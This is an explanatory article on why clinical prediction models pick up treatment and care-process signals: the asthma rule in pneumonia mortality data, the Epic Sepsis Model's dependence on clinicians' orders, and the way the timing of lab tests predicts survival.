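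## Asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia

A diagnosis can predict a good outcome because of the treatment it leads to. In the best-known example, from a University of Pittsburgh project in the 1990s, a program analyzing hospital records produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors would expect the opposite, since both diseases make it harder to breathe. The usual explanation is that asthma stood in for care that the pneumonia data did not record, whereas allopurinol probably stood in for illness that the heart failure calculator did not measure.

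### Choosing patients to treat at home

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, according to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). The Pittsburgh researchers wanted to find as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the intended user as a doctor who is unsure whether to admit a patient. Ideally, the model would need only a few findings, and the doctor could apply it on paper.

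The data covered 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of them died in hospital. Clinical experts chose 46 inputs with a known or suspected link to mortality, including asthma, so favoring known risk factors would not have excluded it. The researchers built their models on 9,847 of the patients and tested the models on the other 4,352.

Cooper's team used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, as the reference for seven other methods: a neural network, a rule learner, a tree of small regressions, a simple Bayesian classifier, two methods that search for the variables most directly tied to survival, and a method that looks up the 400 most similar past patients. Because the aim was to send people home, the main measure of error was the share of patients who died among those predicted to survive. Among the 30% of patients each method rated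 safest, fewer than 1.5% died. Over the whole range tested, the eight error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other. The team estimated that confirming a difference from logistic regression would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the method and the threshold.

The rule learner produced rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above a certain level, predict low risk". A second program then chose a subset of these rules. Ambrosino and colleagues could make this program more cautious by raising the penalty for labelling a patient "low risk" who then died. When this penalty was 30 times the penalty for the opposite error, the chosen rules labelled 35% of the test patients low risk. Of these 1,521 patients, 15 died, which matched the 1% mortality that the project's clinicians considered acceptable.

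Neither of these papers mentions the asthma rule. The account of it comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the Pittsburgh project. The paper reports that the rule learner found the pattern in one of the project's datasets and that logistic regression also gave asthma a negative weight.

### How treatment could make asthma look protective

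According to Caruana and colleagues, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk of death to below average. The researchers' data included asthma history and whether each patient survived, but none of the 46 inputs recorded intensive care. The models therefore predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, even though the treatment was what lowered it.

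Unlike the causal diagram for a proxy drug, the diagram for this case has a path from the predictor to the outcome, running from asthma to faster care to survival. The rule is therefore accurate for patients who get the usual care. It fails only if someone uses it to change that care, as the project intended.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people have asthma and an otherwise mild pneumonia, and that 8 of them would die with prompt intensive care and 50 would die at home. A model fitted to hospital records would estimate their risk of death at 0.8%, below the project's 1% target, and doctors who followed it would send them home, causing 42 additional deaths. People who died at home would not appear in inpatient records, so retraining the model on newer inpatient records might not correct the rule.

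Cooper and colleagues explicitly assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. If the treatment explanation is right, this assumption is false for asthma patients. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have tested it, but they reject such a trial as unethical because some severely ill people would have to stay at home. They suggest instead randomising doctors to work with or without the model and comparing their patients' outcomes.

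The asthma rule also influenced which model the project chose. Caruana's paper reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On the 14,199 patients, their advantage was about 0.02. The team assumed that the networks had picked up the asthma pattern too. They could have repaired that, for example by removing the asthma input or retraining without asthma patients, but they could not inspect a network for similar patterns they had not thought of. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive treatment, and a network might then associate pregnancy with low risk. The project chose logistic regression because a researcher could see the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

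### A model that shows each input's contribution

In 2015, Caruana's team returned to the 14,199 patients with a method meant to combine the accuracy of complex models with the readability of simple ones. Logistic regression gives each numerical input a single weight, so every additional year of age adds the same amount to the risk score. A generalised additive model replaces the weight with a curve, which can be flat up to 50 and then rise. The version used here also includes some pairs of inputs:

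log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In this formula, p is the risk of death and β₀ is a baseline, the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two inputs together, which can show, for example, that cancer matters more at some ages than at others. The algorithm first builds the single curves out of many small decision trees. It then ranks the possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining error. For pneumonia it kept 10 of 1,035 pairs, which made 56 terms in all. Because the terms are added together, a doctor can look at the graphs and see everything the model does with an input.

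The graphs use a log-odds scale. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, a term of +1 raises it to 23%, and a term of −1 lowers it to 4%. Age contributes −0.27 below 50 and +0.35 at 86, so an 86-year-old's odds of death are about 1.9 times those of an otherwise identical 45-year-old, ignoring the pairwise interaction terms.

The asthma term was negative again. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which no one had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect the reason is the same as for asthma, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care. They recommend investigating both terms, and removing or editing them if the suspicion proves right.

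However, it isn't obvious what the chest pain input measures. The 1997 paper describes the same patients and lists only one chest pain input, "pleuritic chest pain", a sharp pain on breathing in that pneumonia itself can cause. A history of chest pain suggests an old heart problem, whereas pleuritic pain is a symptom of the present infection and might predict survival for reasons unrelated to faster care. An expert could therefore misread the graph if its label is wrong. The two lists also disagree on whether the blood pressure input is systolic or diastolic.

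The additive model with pairs had an AUROC of 0.858 on the test patients. Without the pairs it scored 0.854, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests (which average many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. The paper gives no margins of error. With 451 deaths in the test set, each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.02 either way, but the differences between models are more certain because every model was scored on the same patients. The result supports the claim that using a readable model did not reduce accuracy here, but it is weaker evidence that the additive model was more accurate than the others.

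### Was it really the treatment?

The treatment explanation is plausible, and Caruana's team thanks two of the Pittsburgh researchers, who both have medical degrees, for help with the data and the model. But the paper doesn't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care, how soon they got there, or how many would have died without that care, and none of this could be worked out from the table of 46 inputs.

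Later studies found the same association in other hospitals, and some fit the explanation poorly. *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* (Zein and Erzurum, 2017) examines people admitted with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. Its main sample, from US hospitals in 2012, had 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without. After adjustment for age, other diseases and several other factors, patients with asthma had 59% lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.41, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.45) and 41% lower odds of sepsis. Four other datasets gave similar results.

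In the same sample, asthma patients were less likely to go to intensive care (odds ratio 0.80, 0.64 to 0.99). If they survived because they went there more often, the ratio should have been above 1, so that explanation may not hold in newer data. It could still be right for the 1980s, when hospitals may have handled asthma differently. Asthma patients may also get faster treatment on ordinary wards.

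Zein and Erzurum favour a biological explanation. In asthma, parts of the immune system are constantly active, which might help the body clear bacteria sooner. HealthDay's *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017) adds that patients with other atopic (allergic) conditions, such as eczema, had a similar reduction in risk. That fits a shared immune mechanism better than it fits special emergency care for asthma. However, the study used hospital records and did not test the mechanism.

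The way hospitals record diagnoses could also produce the association. The study identified asthma from ICD-9 codes, which staff assign from the patient's chart. Staff may leave out mild asthma when a patient is dying of several serious conditions but code it when little else is wrong. An asthma code would then partly indicate that the patient had few other problems. Zein and Erzurum don't report a test of this.

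Doctors may also, out of caution, admit people with asthma for milder infections, which would make them healthier on arrival than other patients. *Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* gives some evidence against this. Among 1,520 patients in 75 British hospitals during the 2009 flu pandemic, 11.2% of those with asthma died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of the rest. Yet more of the asthma patients needed oxygen on admission (36.4%, against 26%), so they were not simply the milder cases. In the study's statistical model, earlier admission and the inhaled steroids that many asthma patients were already taking explained the difference. This supports a broader version of the treatment explanation, in which the care that lowers risk begins before intensive care and partly before admission.

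Other results are mixed. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) found that among people with severe sepsis in intensive care, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma. Access to intensive care cannot explain that gap, because all the patients were already there, but those with asthma may have been less ill when they arrived. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) found that pneumonia patients with asthma were younger than other patients but did no better. In the general population, *Adults with current asthma but not former asthma* found a 37% higher death rate among people with current asthma.

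The right use of the asthma term depends on which explanation is true. If an active immune system protects these patients, they would be at low risk at home too, and ignoring their asthma would keep some of them in hospital unnecessarily. If prompt treatment protects them, sending them home could kill them. Inpatient records are compatible with both explanations. Since an unnecessary admission does less harm than a preventable death, the Pittsburgh team reasonably distrusted the term before anyone had established why asthma predicted low risk.

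### What happens when the term is removed

Caruana and colleagues propose two ways to edit the model. An expert can delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average risk score. With the asthma term deleted, a patient with asthma gets about the same prediction as an otherwise identical patient without it. If asthma raises the risk of people treated at home, this prediction is still too low, and the expert has to supply a better value because it can't be calculated from the data.

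Either edit is likely to make the model less accurate on the test patients, because asthma was associated with survival among inpatients. The paper reports AUROCs only for the unedited models, so the size of the loss is unknown. Someone who judged the edited model by the usual accuracy tests would be inclined to undo the edit.

Deleting a term from a finished model leaves the other terms unchanged. If researchers instead drop the asthma column and refit the model, inputs correlated with asthma can take over its signal. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are obvious candidates. Caruana's team gives a general warning that removing an input and retraining the model changes the remaining graphs.

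The pneumonia data contain an extreme case of this. One of the 46 inputs is the number of diseases that a patient has, out of ten listed conditions, and asthma is one of the ten. Anyone who knows this number and the other nine diagnoses can work out by subtraction whether the patient has asthma, and a regression can do the same through its weights. Suppose asthma had a weight of −0.5. After the column is dropped, the model can lower the weight on the number of diseases by 0.5 and raise the weight on each of the other nine conditions by 0.5:

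| Patient has | Change from the disease count | Change from the other diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma only | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Diabetes only | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Asthma and diabetes | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Every patient with asthma still gets the reduction of 0.5, and nobody else does. An ordinary regression would reproduce its old predictions exactly without asthma as an input. A penalised regression or a set of trees would probably recover only part of the signal, because the weights needed are larger and the pattern is harder to find. Because of the overlap, the graph for the number of diseases may already include part of the asthma signal before the model is edited, and deleting the asthma term would not remove that part.

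Larger models have many more such overlaps. Caruana's team also predicted readmission to hospital within 30 days from 3,956 inputs. For one high-risk patient shown in the paper, the six largest contributions to the risk score were all drugs, namely two chemotherapy drugs, one that doctors give alongside chemotherapy, two steroids and a treatment for nausea. Together they add 1.54 to the score, which multiplies the odds of readmission by 4.7. The team interprets them as signs of a cancer that is not responding to treatment. If someone deleted the nausea drug because it does not cause readmissions, the other five would still carry most of the same information. The model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for an expert to check by eye.

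The Pittsburgh group later changed the data and the outcome instead of the model's terms. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients from five institutions, some treated in hospital and others as outpatients. Its models predicted "dire outcomes", defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. An asthma patient who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care therefore counted as having a dire outcome, whereas the earlier data would have recorded only that the patient survived. But patients whose early treatment prevented respiratory failure still appear in the data as if they had never been in danger.

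## Antibiotic orders in a hospital sepsis alarm

The pneumonia data left out the care that may have kept asthma patients alive. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that hundreds of American hospitals have used, had the opposite problem because its inputs included antibiotic treatment, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. A score that rises after such an order can be accurate but too late to help the doctor who placed the order.

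About a third of hospital deaths in the United States involve sepsis, and patients do better if treatment starts early. But the first symptoms are vague, and according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), doctors still miss many cases. An early warning is therefore most useful for patients whose doctors don't yet suspect sepsis.

### How an order reveals a suspicion

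Epic Systems, whose medical record software many American hospitals use, released the first version of the model in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression that Epic developed on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The software gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's medical centre chose 6.

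Antibiotics don't cause sepsis. They predict it because an infection produces symptoms, the symptoms make a doctor suspicious, and the suspicious doctor orders antibiotics. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, express this chain as a formula for patients who are alike in the model's other inputs:

P(order | sepsis) − P(order | no sepsis) = (q₁ − q₀) × (b₁ − b₀)

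Here b₁ is the chance that a doctor suspects sepsis in a patient who has it, and b₀ is the chance that the doctor suspects it in a patient without it. The chance of an antibiotic order is q₁ if the doctor suspects sepsis and q₀ otherwise. The formula assumes that sepsis affects the order only through the doctor's suspicion.

Suppose doctors suspect sepsis in 80% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. They order antibiotics for 90% of the patients they suspect and, for other reasons, 5% of the rest. Then 73% of patients with sepsis have an order, compared with 13.5% of the others. The formula gives this difference as 0.85 × 0.70, or about 0.60. A model with the order as its only input would have an AUROC of about 0.80. Before the doctors acted, no patient would have had an order, and the same model would have had an AUROC of 0.5. If a hospital routinely gave antibiotics to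 everyone, q₁ and q₀ would be equal and the order would never carry information about sepsis.

### The developer's figure and Michigan's

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists both AUROCs.

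Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the difference to how Epic defined the outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. An antibiotic order could be both an input to the model and part of the definition of the outcome.

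Cull and colleagues' result at another hospital fits this explanation. They defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). But the definition of sepsis is unlikely to be the only cause. In nine other hospitals that Patel's team reviewed, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A fairly low AUROC could therefore be expected at a large referral centre like Michigan's.

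Accounts differ on which scores the 2021 study counted. According to the university's article, the researchers removed alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later Michigan paper, describes the 2021 figure as covering all scores before the onset of sepsis. The later paper is probably right, since its own result using all scores before onset was 0.62, almost the same as the 2021 figure.

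### Scores before and after the first order

Kamran's team examined 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met either of two official American definitions. They then looked for the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that can reveal poor circulation), as a sign that a clinician had begun to act.

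In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A model can thus give a high score hours before the official onset but after the doctor has placed the order. To find out how often this happened, the researchers calculated the AUROC three times, each time with an earlier cut-off for patients with sepsis. A patient's result was the highest score before the cut-off.

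| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the last measure, the model did no better than flagging patients at random. About 5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients.

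The researchers also repeated the analysis for each type of order. The AUROC was 0.61 when they counted only scores from before a fluid order, and 0.53 when they counted only scores from before a blood culture. It was 0.55 with a cut-off at the first treatment and 0.49 with a cut-off at the first diagnostic test of either kind. So antibiotics may not be the main clue. Doctors often order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis, usually before treating it. By the time antibiotics appear in the record, other inputs may already have changed in response to the same suspicion.

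A smaller study in an emergency department also found late alerts. Researchers had hoped the model would prompt doctors to order antibiotics, but many alerts came after the doctors had started the order, The Hospitalist reported.

### What else could lower the figure

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 doesn't measure how much the model relied on orders, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less information of every kind. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment.

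Kamran and colleagues tried to separate these effects in two ways. First they divided the sepsis cases into five groups by the number of orders available. In every group the model did worse before treatment than before the criteria were met, although the gap was smaller in groups with more orders. They then built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment.

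The comparison model lost 0.09 and Epic's lost 0.15. If the smaller loss reflects everything other than orders, Epic's use of orders accounts for the remaining 0.06 or so. This estimate is rough, because two models can lose different amounts when early data are scarce. It could also be too low. Yang and colleagues point out that a worried clinician may take extra measurements of the patient, so even a model that doesn't use orders can partly reflect the clinician's suspicion.

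The cut-off may also have removed some scores that could still have been useful as a warning. A lactate test was the first sign of action in 47.1% of the sepsis cases, and 38% of lactate orders came from order sets, which are ready-made groups of orders. Some of these tests may have been routine, ordered before anyone suspected sepsis.

Using each patient's highest score also tends to rank patients with more scores higher, because they have more chances of a high one. Kamran's paper does not discuss this problem. If a model produced independent random numbers, a patient with n scores would have a higher maximum than a patient with m scores with probability n / (n + m).

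In the Michigan data, the median patient with sepsis met the criteria after 5 hours, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours. If each patient got one random score an hour, and only scores from before the criteria were met counted, the patient with sepsis would have the higher maximum 5 times in 91, an AUROC of about 0.05. The median stay with sepsis lasted 268 hours, so if every score up to discharge counted, the same random scores would have an AUROC of about 0.76.

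Real scores change slowly from one hour to the next, so the distortion must be far smaller than this. But it would still raise the first figure in the table and lower the other two, and could help explain why a model scored below 0.5. The calculation assumes that the researchers always used the whole stay of patients without sepsis. They seem to have done so, since their percentages imply that about a fifth of these patients set off an alert under each of the three rules.

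Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, describe the same problem in studies of the model's second version, but they expect it to raise the AUROC in those studies. Most of their patients without sepsis left within hours, so these patients had few chances to receive a high score.

The 0.47 is therefore good evidence that the first version gave Michigan's doctors little early warning. It is weaker evidence about why, and we don't know how much the antibiotic input contributed.

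### What changed in version 2

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the critical Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version uses gradient-boosted trees instead of logistic regression. Epic also adopted a different definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of both infection and failing organs. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported from company documents that Epic had reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and now recommended training it on a hospital's own data.

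The inputs still include information about patients' care. Dutta's team lists drugs given and procedures, along with diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs and nurses' assessments.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four American health systems, 7,401 of them with sepsis. Each system had adjusted the model to its own past patients before switching it on. The researchers measured the AUROC up to the time of sepsis, then again up to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if that came earlier. They also found the threshold for each system at which the model would flag 60% of its sepsis cases.

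| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Moving the cut-off to the first antibiotic order lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.03, so most of the model's ability to rank patients did not depend on those orders. Among the cases the model detected at Michigan, the warning came a median of about seven hours before the first order.

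The same score did not mean the same thing at every hospital. Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14 to detect the same share of cases that Emory could detect with a threshold of 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get far too many alerts.

Even with a local threshold, between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. Staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours.

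The last row of the table reflects a limit on how early the model can work. Epic advises hospitals to ignore first-hour scores for patients without a complete blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour but had not had the test. This removed 30% of cases at Michigan, so the model's 60% there is about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

### Why the gain has no single explanation

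Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis. Its AUROC before sepsis ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the new version did better in each. Easier patients or a more favourable definition therefore cannot explain the difference.

The two versions differed in several ways. The new one used a different algorithm and different inputs, and was trained on local patients with the same definition of sepsis that the researchers used to test it. The old one was trained on patients from other hospitals, with sepsis defined by billing codes. No health system tested a model with only one of these changes, so we cannot tell how much Epic gained by relying less on antibiotic orders.

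Local training is probably not the whole explanation. Tuttle's team tested the new version without local training on 31,951 hospital visits in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston and found an AUROC of 0.86, within the range of the four adjusted models. But the patients were different and the researchers selected scores differently, so it's unclear from this result how much local training would have added.

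The first version's 0.47 is also not directly comparable with the second's 0.80 to 0.90, because the earlier study covered people admitted to hospital, while the later one included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Many of those who went home are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Dutta's team, for example, found that version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 across all their patients but only 0.75 among those admitted through the emergency department.

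Length of stay could also have contributed. Among patients without sepsis, the median stay was about 5 hours at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with 17 hours at Michigan and a day in Oregon. Emory and MetroHealth had the higher AUROCs, as expected from the problem with maximum scores. Wong's team offers another explanation, that patients at Michigan and Oregon had more complicated illnesses and more often developed sepsis after some time in hospital.

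Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour after arrival instead of using each patient's maximum score for the whole stay. At each hour, they took a patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.86 by the usual method. Part of the difference is that the hourly comparison is a harder task. Most sepsis began soon after arrival, when scores also tended to be high, and comparing patients at the same hour removes the benefit of that shared timing. The hourly comparison is still closer to what a doctor needs to know when an alert appears.

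### When the definition of sepsis contains the order

Even with a cut-off at the first order, the outcome still depends on the doctor's judgment. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong's team applied it, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only after a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated therefore counts as not having it, and if the model correctly flagged that patient, the study would record a false alarm. An early warning would matter most for these patients, but the published AUROCs don't measure how well the model finds them.

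The model's alerts could also have affected its test results. All four health systems showed the new version's alerts to staff, who might have responded by ordering cultures and antibiotics, and those orders could have completed the criteria for counting a patient as having sepsis. A large effect is unlikely, because Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the new version, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

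Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running version 2 without showing its scores to anyone. They trained it on about 250,000 patient encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and tested it on 198,494 later ones. The AUROC was 0.94 under SEP-1, the definition used for American hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under a third definition used for public health surveillance. The number of sepsis cases varied even more, from 2,366 under SEP-1 to 5,832 under Sepsis-3. A model's reported accuracy therefore depends partly on how researchers define sepsis.

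They then discarded scores from after an order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics. The AUROC fell slightly under SEP-1, which dates onset from symptoms and failing organs, and not at all under the other two definitions. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model doesn't need the orders, because the result depends in part on how the study dated sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, onset was already the time of the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so there were few later scores left to discard. The 0.89 itself is better evidence, because it comes almost entirely from scores before either order.

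Lactate orders are not part of the Sepsis-3 definition, but the AUROC still fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with a cut-off at the first lactate order. Dutta overlooks this result in the discussion, reporting no significant loss before clinicians recognised sepsis. The drop may not mean that the model relies on lactate orders, however, because the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That measure tends to rise when the outcome is more common, so the analysis may have kept a group with a larger share of septic patients, who would also be harder to tell from the others. Yang and colleagues warn that any such cut-off changes the mix of patients as well as the information available.

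### Future data and judgments already made

Kamran's paper calls the use of scores from after sepsis was recognized "label leakage". Yang and colleagues propose reserving "leakage" for information that did not exist when the model made its prediction, such as a discharge code or a test result the laboratory had not yet reported. Researchers can prevent this error by reconstructing the record as it stood at the time of prediction.

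If a doctor orders antibiotics at 1 p.m., a sepsis score calculated at 2 p.m. can legitimately use that order, and checking the timestamps will reveal no error. But the model then depends on a judgment that the doctor has already made. Evaluators have to ask whether a doctor would already have made that judgment at the stage where the hospital wants help.

The paper's appendix shows how such a model can be more accurate without telling the doctor anything new. Let W be the outcome, A the orders, V the model's other inputs, B the doctor's existing judgment and S the model's score. Adding the orders lowers the smallest achievable log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, by I(W; A | V). This quantity is the information that the orders carry about the outcome once the other inputs are known. But suppose the orders reflect only the doctor's judgment and those other inputs. Then

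I(W; S | V, B) = 0

and the score adds nothing for someone who already knows both. The assumption can fail, because a doctor may forget or misjudge what the record contains, but the result explains why a higher AUROC need not mean a more useful alarm.

Warning times can mislead in the same way. Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at 1 p.m., the alarm sounds at 2 p.m., and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 5 p.m. Measured from the official onset at 5 p.m., the warning time would be three hours, even though the alarm sounded an hour after the doctor had acted.

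A model can depend on the doctor's judgment without harm if its task begins after that judgment. For example, a hospital might want to know which patients already on antibiotics are most likely to need intensive care. The doctor has already ordered the drugs by the time anyone uses this model, so ignoring the order would waste information. Yang and colleagues also accept that organising or passing on an existing judgment can be valuable, for example if it alerts other staff to one doctor's concern. The hospital still has to test the model on its own patients, because its doctors may order the same drugs for different reasons than doctors elsewhere.

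An alert that raises no new suspicion might still improve care by speeding up the response. In a study by Cull and colleagues, the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert from Epic's model. Dutta's team considers this weak evidence because the study compared the periods before and after the alert was introduced and identified patients by billing codes. Staff paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without preventing any deaths.

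Yang and colleagues propose testing any claim that a model detects illness before doctors do against a reference that does not depend on what the doctors later did. Reviewers would read each record only up to a given time, without seeing the model's score, the later treatment or the outcome, and decide whether there was already enough evidence of deterioration. Researchers would then compare the time of the alert with the time of that evidence and the time of the first order. Unlike Sepsis-3, this method could count patients whose doctors never ordered a culture or an antibiotic. It has not yet been tried on patient data.

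## Test orders and the timing of care as predictors

An order for a routine blood test can predict the outcome regardless of the result, just as an antibiotic order can. The time of the order can also predict the outcome, because doctors test patients they are worried about at hours when they would not test others. The order and its time are care-process data, meaning they record what staff did, while the test result measures the patient's body.

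### 272 tests at two Boston hospitals

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared the two kinds of information for 272 laboratory tests. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen at Massachusetts General Hospital or Brigham and Women's Hospital in the year to July 2006. The outcome was whether the record listed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

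The first experiment considered only whether a patient had each test during the year, not the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test predicted whether patients survived for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die than those who did not. Tests of blood gases, which doctors use to check breathing and circulation, had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, including cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. Doctors at these hospitals typically ordered these tests at routine check-ups, so a test order could be a sign of health as well as illness.

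The second experiment compared a test's result and its timing as predictors. For each patient and test, the researchers randomly picked one result from the year and found the previous result, if any. One model used the two values and whether the laboratory had flagged them as high or low. The other used the hour and day of each test and the time between the two tests. Both models also included age, sex and race.

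Of the 272 tests, 210 were repeated often enough for this comparison. For 36 of these, neither the values nor the timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the values did for 118 (68%) of the other 174. For 127 tests, a model with both did better than either alone, so timing and values carried partly different information. For readmission within 30 days, timing was the better predictor in 56 of 70 tests.

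Each of these models deliberately used only one kind of test. A working model can estimate how ill a patient is from many results and diagnoses, so the timing of any single test would probably add less. The 68% is good evidence that timing is a strong predictor, but it doesn't show that timing would matter more than results in a full model.

### A normal result at four in the morning

The white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection, is an example. Of the 227,505 patients who had this test, 92.9% were alive at the end of the study, compared with 95.0% of all patients. This implies that about 96% of patients who did not have the test were alive. After adjustment for age, sex and race, the odds of death were 1.45 times as high in patients who had the test as in those who did not.

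The result mattered too. Survival was 94.3% after a normal count, 86.7% after a low one and 87.9% after a high one. But patients with a normal count at an unusual time could do as badly as patients with an abnormal count at an ordinary time, or much worse:

| Normal count | Survival | Abnormal count | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 4 a.m. | 85.4% | At 4 p.m. | 93.0% | 91.4% |
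| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The hour of a test is a proxy predictor for whatever illness kept the patient under observation at 4 a.m. That illness is the underlying risk factor, and the hour itself does no harm. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and add that no clinician would delay a test to improve a patient's chance of survival.

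The white cell count is itself a proxy, since the bacteria, not the count, make the patient ill. But the count rises because the body is responding to infection, while the hour of the test also depends on staff rotas and clinic times. The researchers therefore warn that a model built on such timing might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied.

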